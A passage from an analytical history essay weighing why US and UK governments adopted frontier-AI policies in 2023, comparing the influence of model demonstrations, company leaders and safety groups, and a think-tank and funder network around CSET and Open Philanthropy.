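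These accounts fit together only loosely. Prabhakar's demonstration came before the White House began meeting the companies' chief executives in May. The film reached cinemas in July, so it could have reinforced Biden's worries but couldn't have started the policy. Fake pictures and cloned voices better explain why the order covers labelling AI-generated content than why it covers models that evade control. Staff wrote most of the order, and the people who chose the 10²⁶ threshold may have been persuaded by different things than Biden was.

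Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser who had tested GPT-3 at CSET, would know more about that. But his best-known interview on the subject, with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, took place in March 2025, after he had left government and Trump had revoked the order. It dealt mainly with how soon very powerful AI would arrive and what the government should do about it. Even a detailed account from that date would need checking against papers from 2023, because people tend to remember their earlier views as closer to their current ones than they were.

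In Britain the evidence more directly suggests that the companies and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement influenced the government. Its policy paper of March 2023 left AI mostly to existing regulators. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. Two weeks later he announced the summit. In a speech on 26 October he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases people could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the extinction statement in full. No official text or speech provides comparable evidence that a CSET explainer had influence.

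The British government had already written a sentence about "non-aligned" AGI in 2021, so Sunak's officials had something to build on. But twenty months passed without a summit, and something in the spring of 2023 prompted the government to hold one.

All these accounts probably understate the explainers' influence, though nothing in them suggests by how much. People remember a talking computer or a meeting with a famous scientist more easily than a briefing paper they read two years earlier, even if the paper helped them understand what they saw.

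### Models, messengers and money

The simplest explanation, that people were persuaded by what they saw the new models do, accounts very well for the timing of the 2023 proposals but much less well for what governments decided to do. Hawley, Prabhakar, Marcus and Hinton all described reacting to what the models did, and the senators had tried them at their own desks. Someone who sees ChatGPT invent a polling place might reasonably ask for warning labels or better accuracy, but nothing in that experience suggests a limit of 10²⁶ calculations or a test for self-replication.

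China is a useful comparison because its officials saw the same breakthrough but had much less contact with American and British safety groups. In April 2023 its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, which required security assessments and banned false information and content that conflicted with socialist values. The final rules, which took effect in August, barely address losing control of a model. China's different response to the same technology suggests that officials' priorities and advisers shaped the content of the rules. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advisers, because China's government had controlled online speech for decades and it signed the Bletchley Declaration that November.

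A second interpretation is that people outside the think tanks supplied the new ideas. The history of the self-replication idea and Sunak's quotation both support this. Altman proposed dangerous-capability tests, outside audits and a compute threshold in his testimony five months before the order. The order's drafters may still have taken the threshold from someone else, such as RAND, which is itself a think tank.

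The senators also brought their own ideas to the companies' proposals. Hawley doubted that any new agency could resist the industry it regulated and preferred to let people sue the companies. Lindsey Graham reached the idea of a licence by comparing AI with nuclear power stations. Blumenthal's principles of transparency, accountability and limits on use came more from his long career in consumer protection than from any theory of AI.

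The third reading is that the old and new sources were partly the same people. The clearest link is Helen Toner, who co-wrote *AI Accidents* and joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. She was one of the directors overseeing Altman when he testified. Open Philanthropy, which paid for most of CSET, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million in 2022. CSET's researchers worked with OpenAI on disinformation before ChatGPT existed. Dario Amodei, who later signed the extinction statement as head of Anthropic, and Paul Scharre of CNAS both helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018.

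The sources outside think tanks were therefore not entirely separate from them. But the people with these connections were not interchangeable. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. The Future of Life Institute got most of its money from other donors, including the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Marcus and IBM's Montgomery did not speak for Open Philanthropy's network, and Hinton had spent the previous decade at Google.

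Open Philanthropy's grants could have helped shape the order through Buchanan or RAND even if Arnold and Toner had never published their brief, so the shared funder also doesn't show that the explainers prepared officials.

The three readings can all be partly true, and they answer somewhat different questions. The models best explain why governments acted in 2023, and the companies and safety groups best explain much of what governments said about frontier models. The network helps explain why those particular groups had ideas ready and people in government who would listen. This combined account fits the dates and documents better than any one reading alone, but the evidence for the network's role is mostly careers and grants, which show that it had the opportunity to influence governments but not that it did.

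Better evidence probably exists. Drafts of the order would show when the clause on evading human control appeared and who proposed it. RAND's recommendations would show whether the threshold came from RAND. Staff emails would show whether *AI Accidents* or *Key Concepts in AI Safety* circulated while staff wrote the sections on infrastructure and health. If so, the explainers would deserve credit for at least those sections. If the emails contained only company documents and papers from 2023, the second reading would be more plausible. Under American law, the public can start requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, though he can keep confidential advice closed for another seven years.
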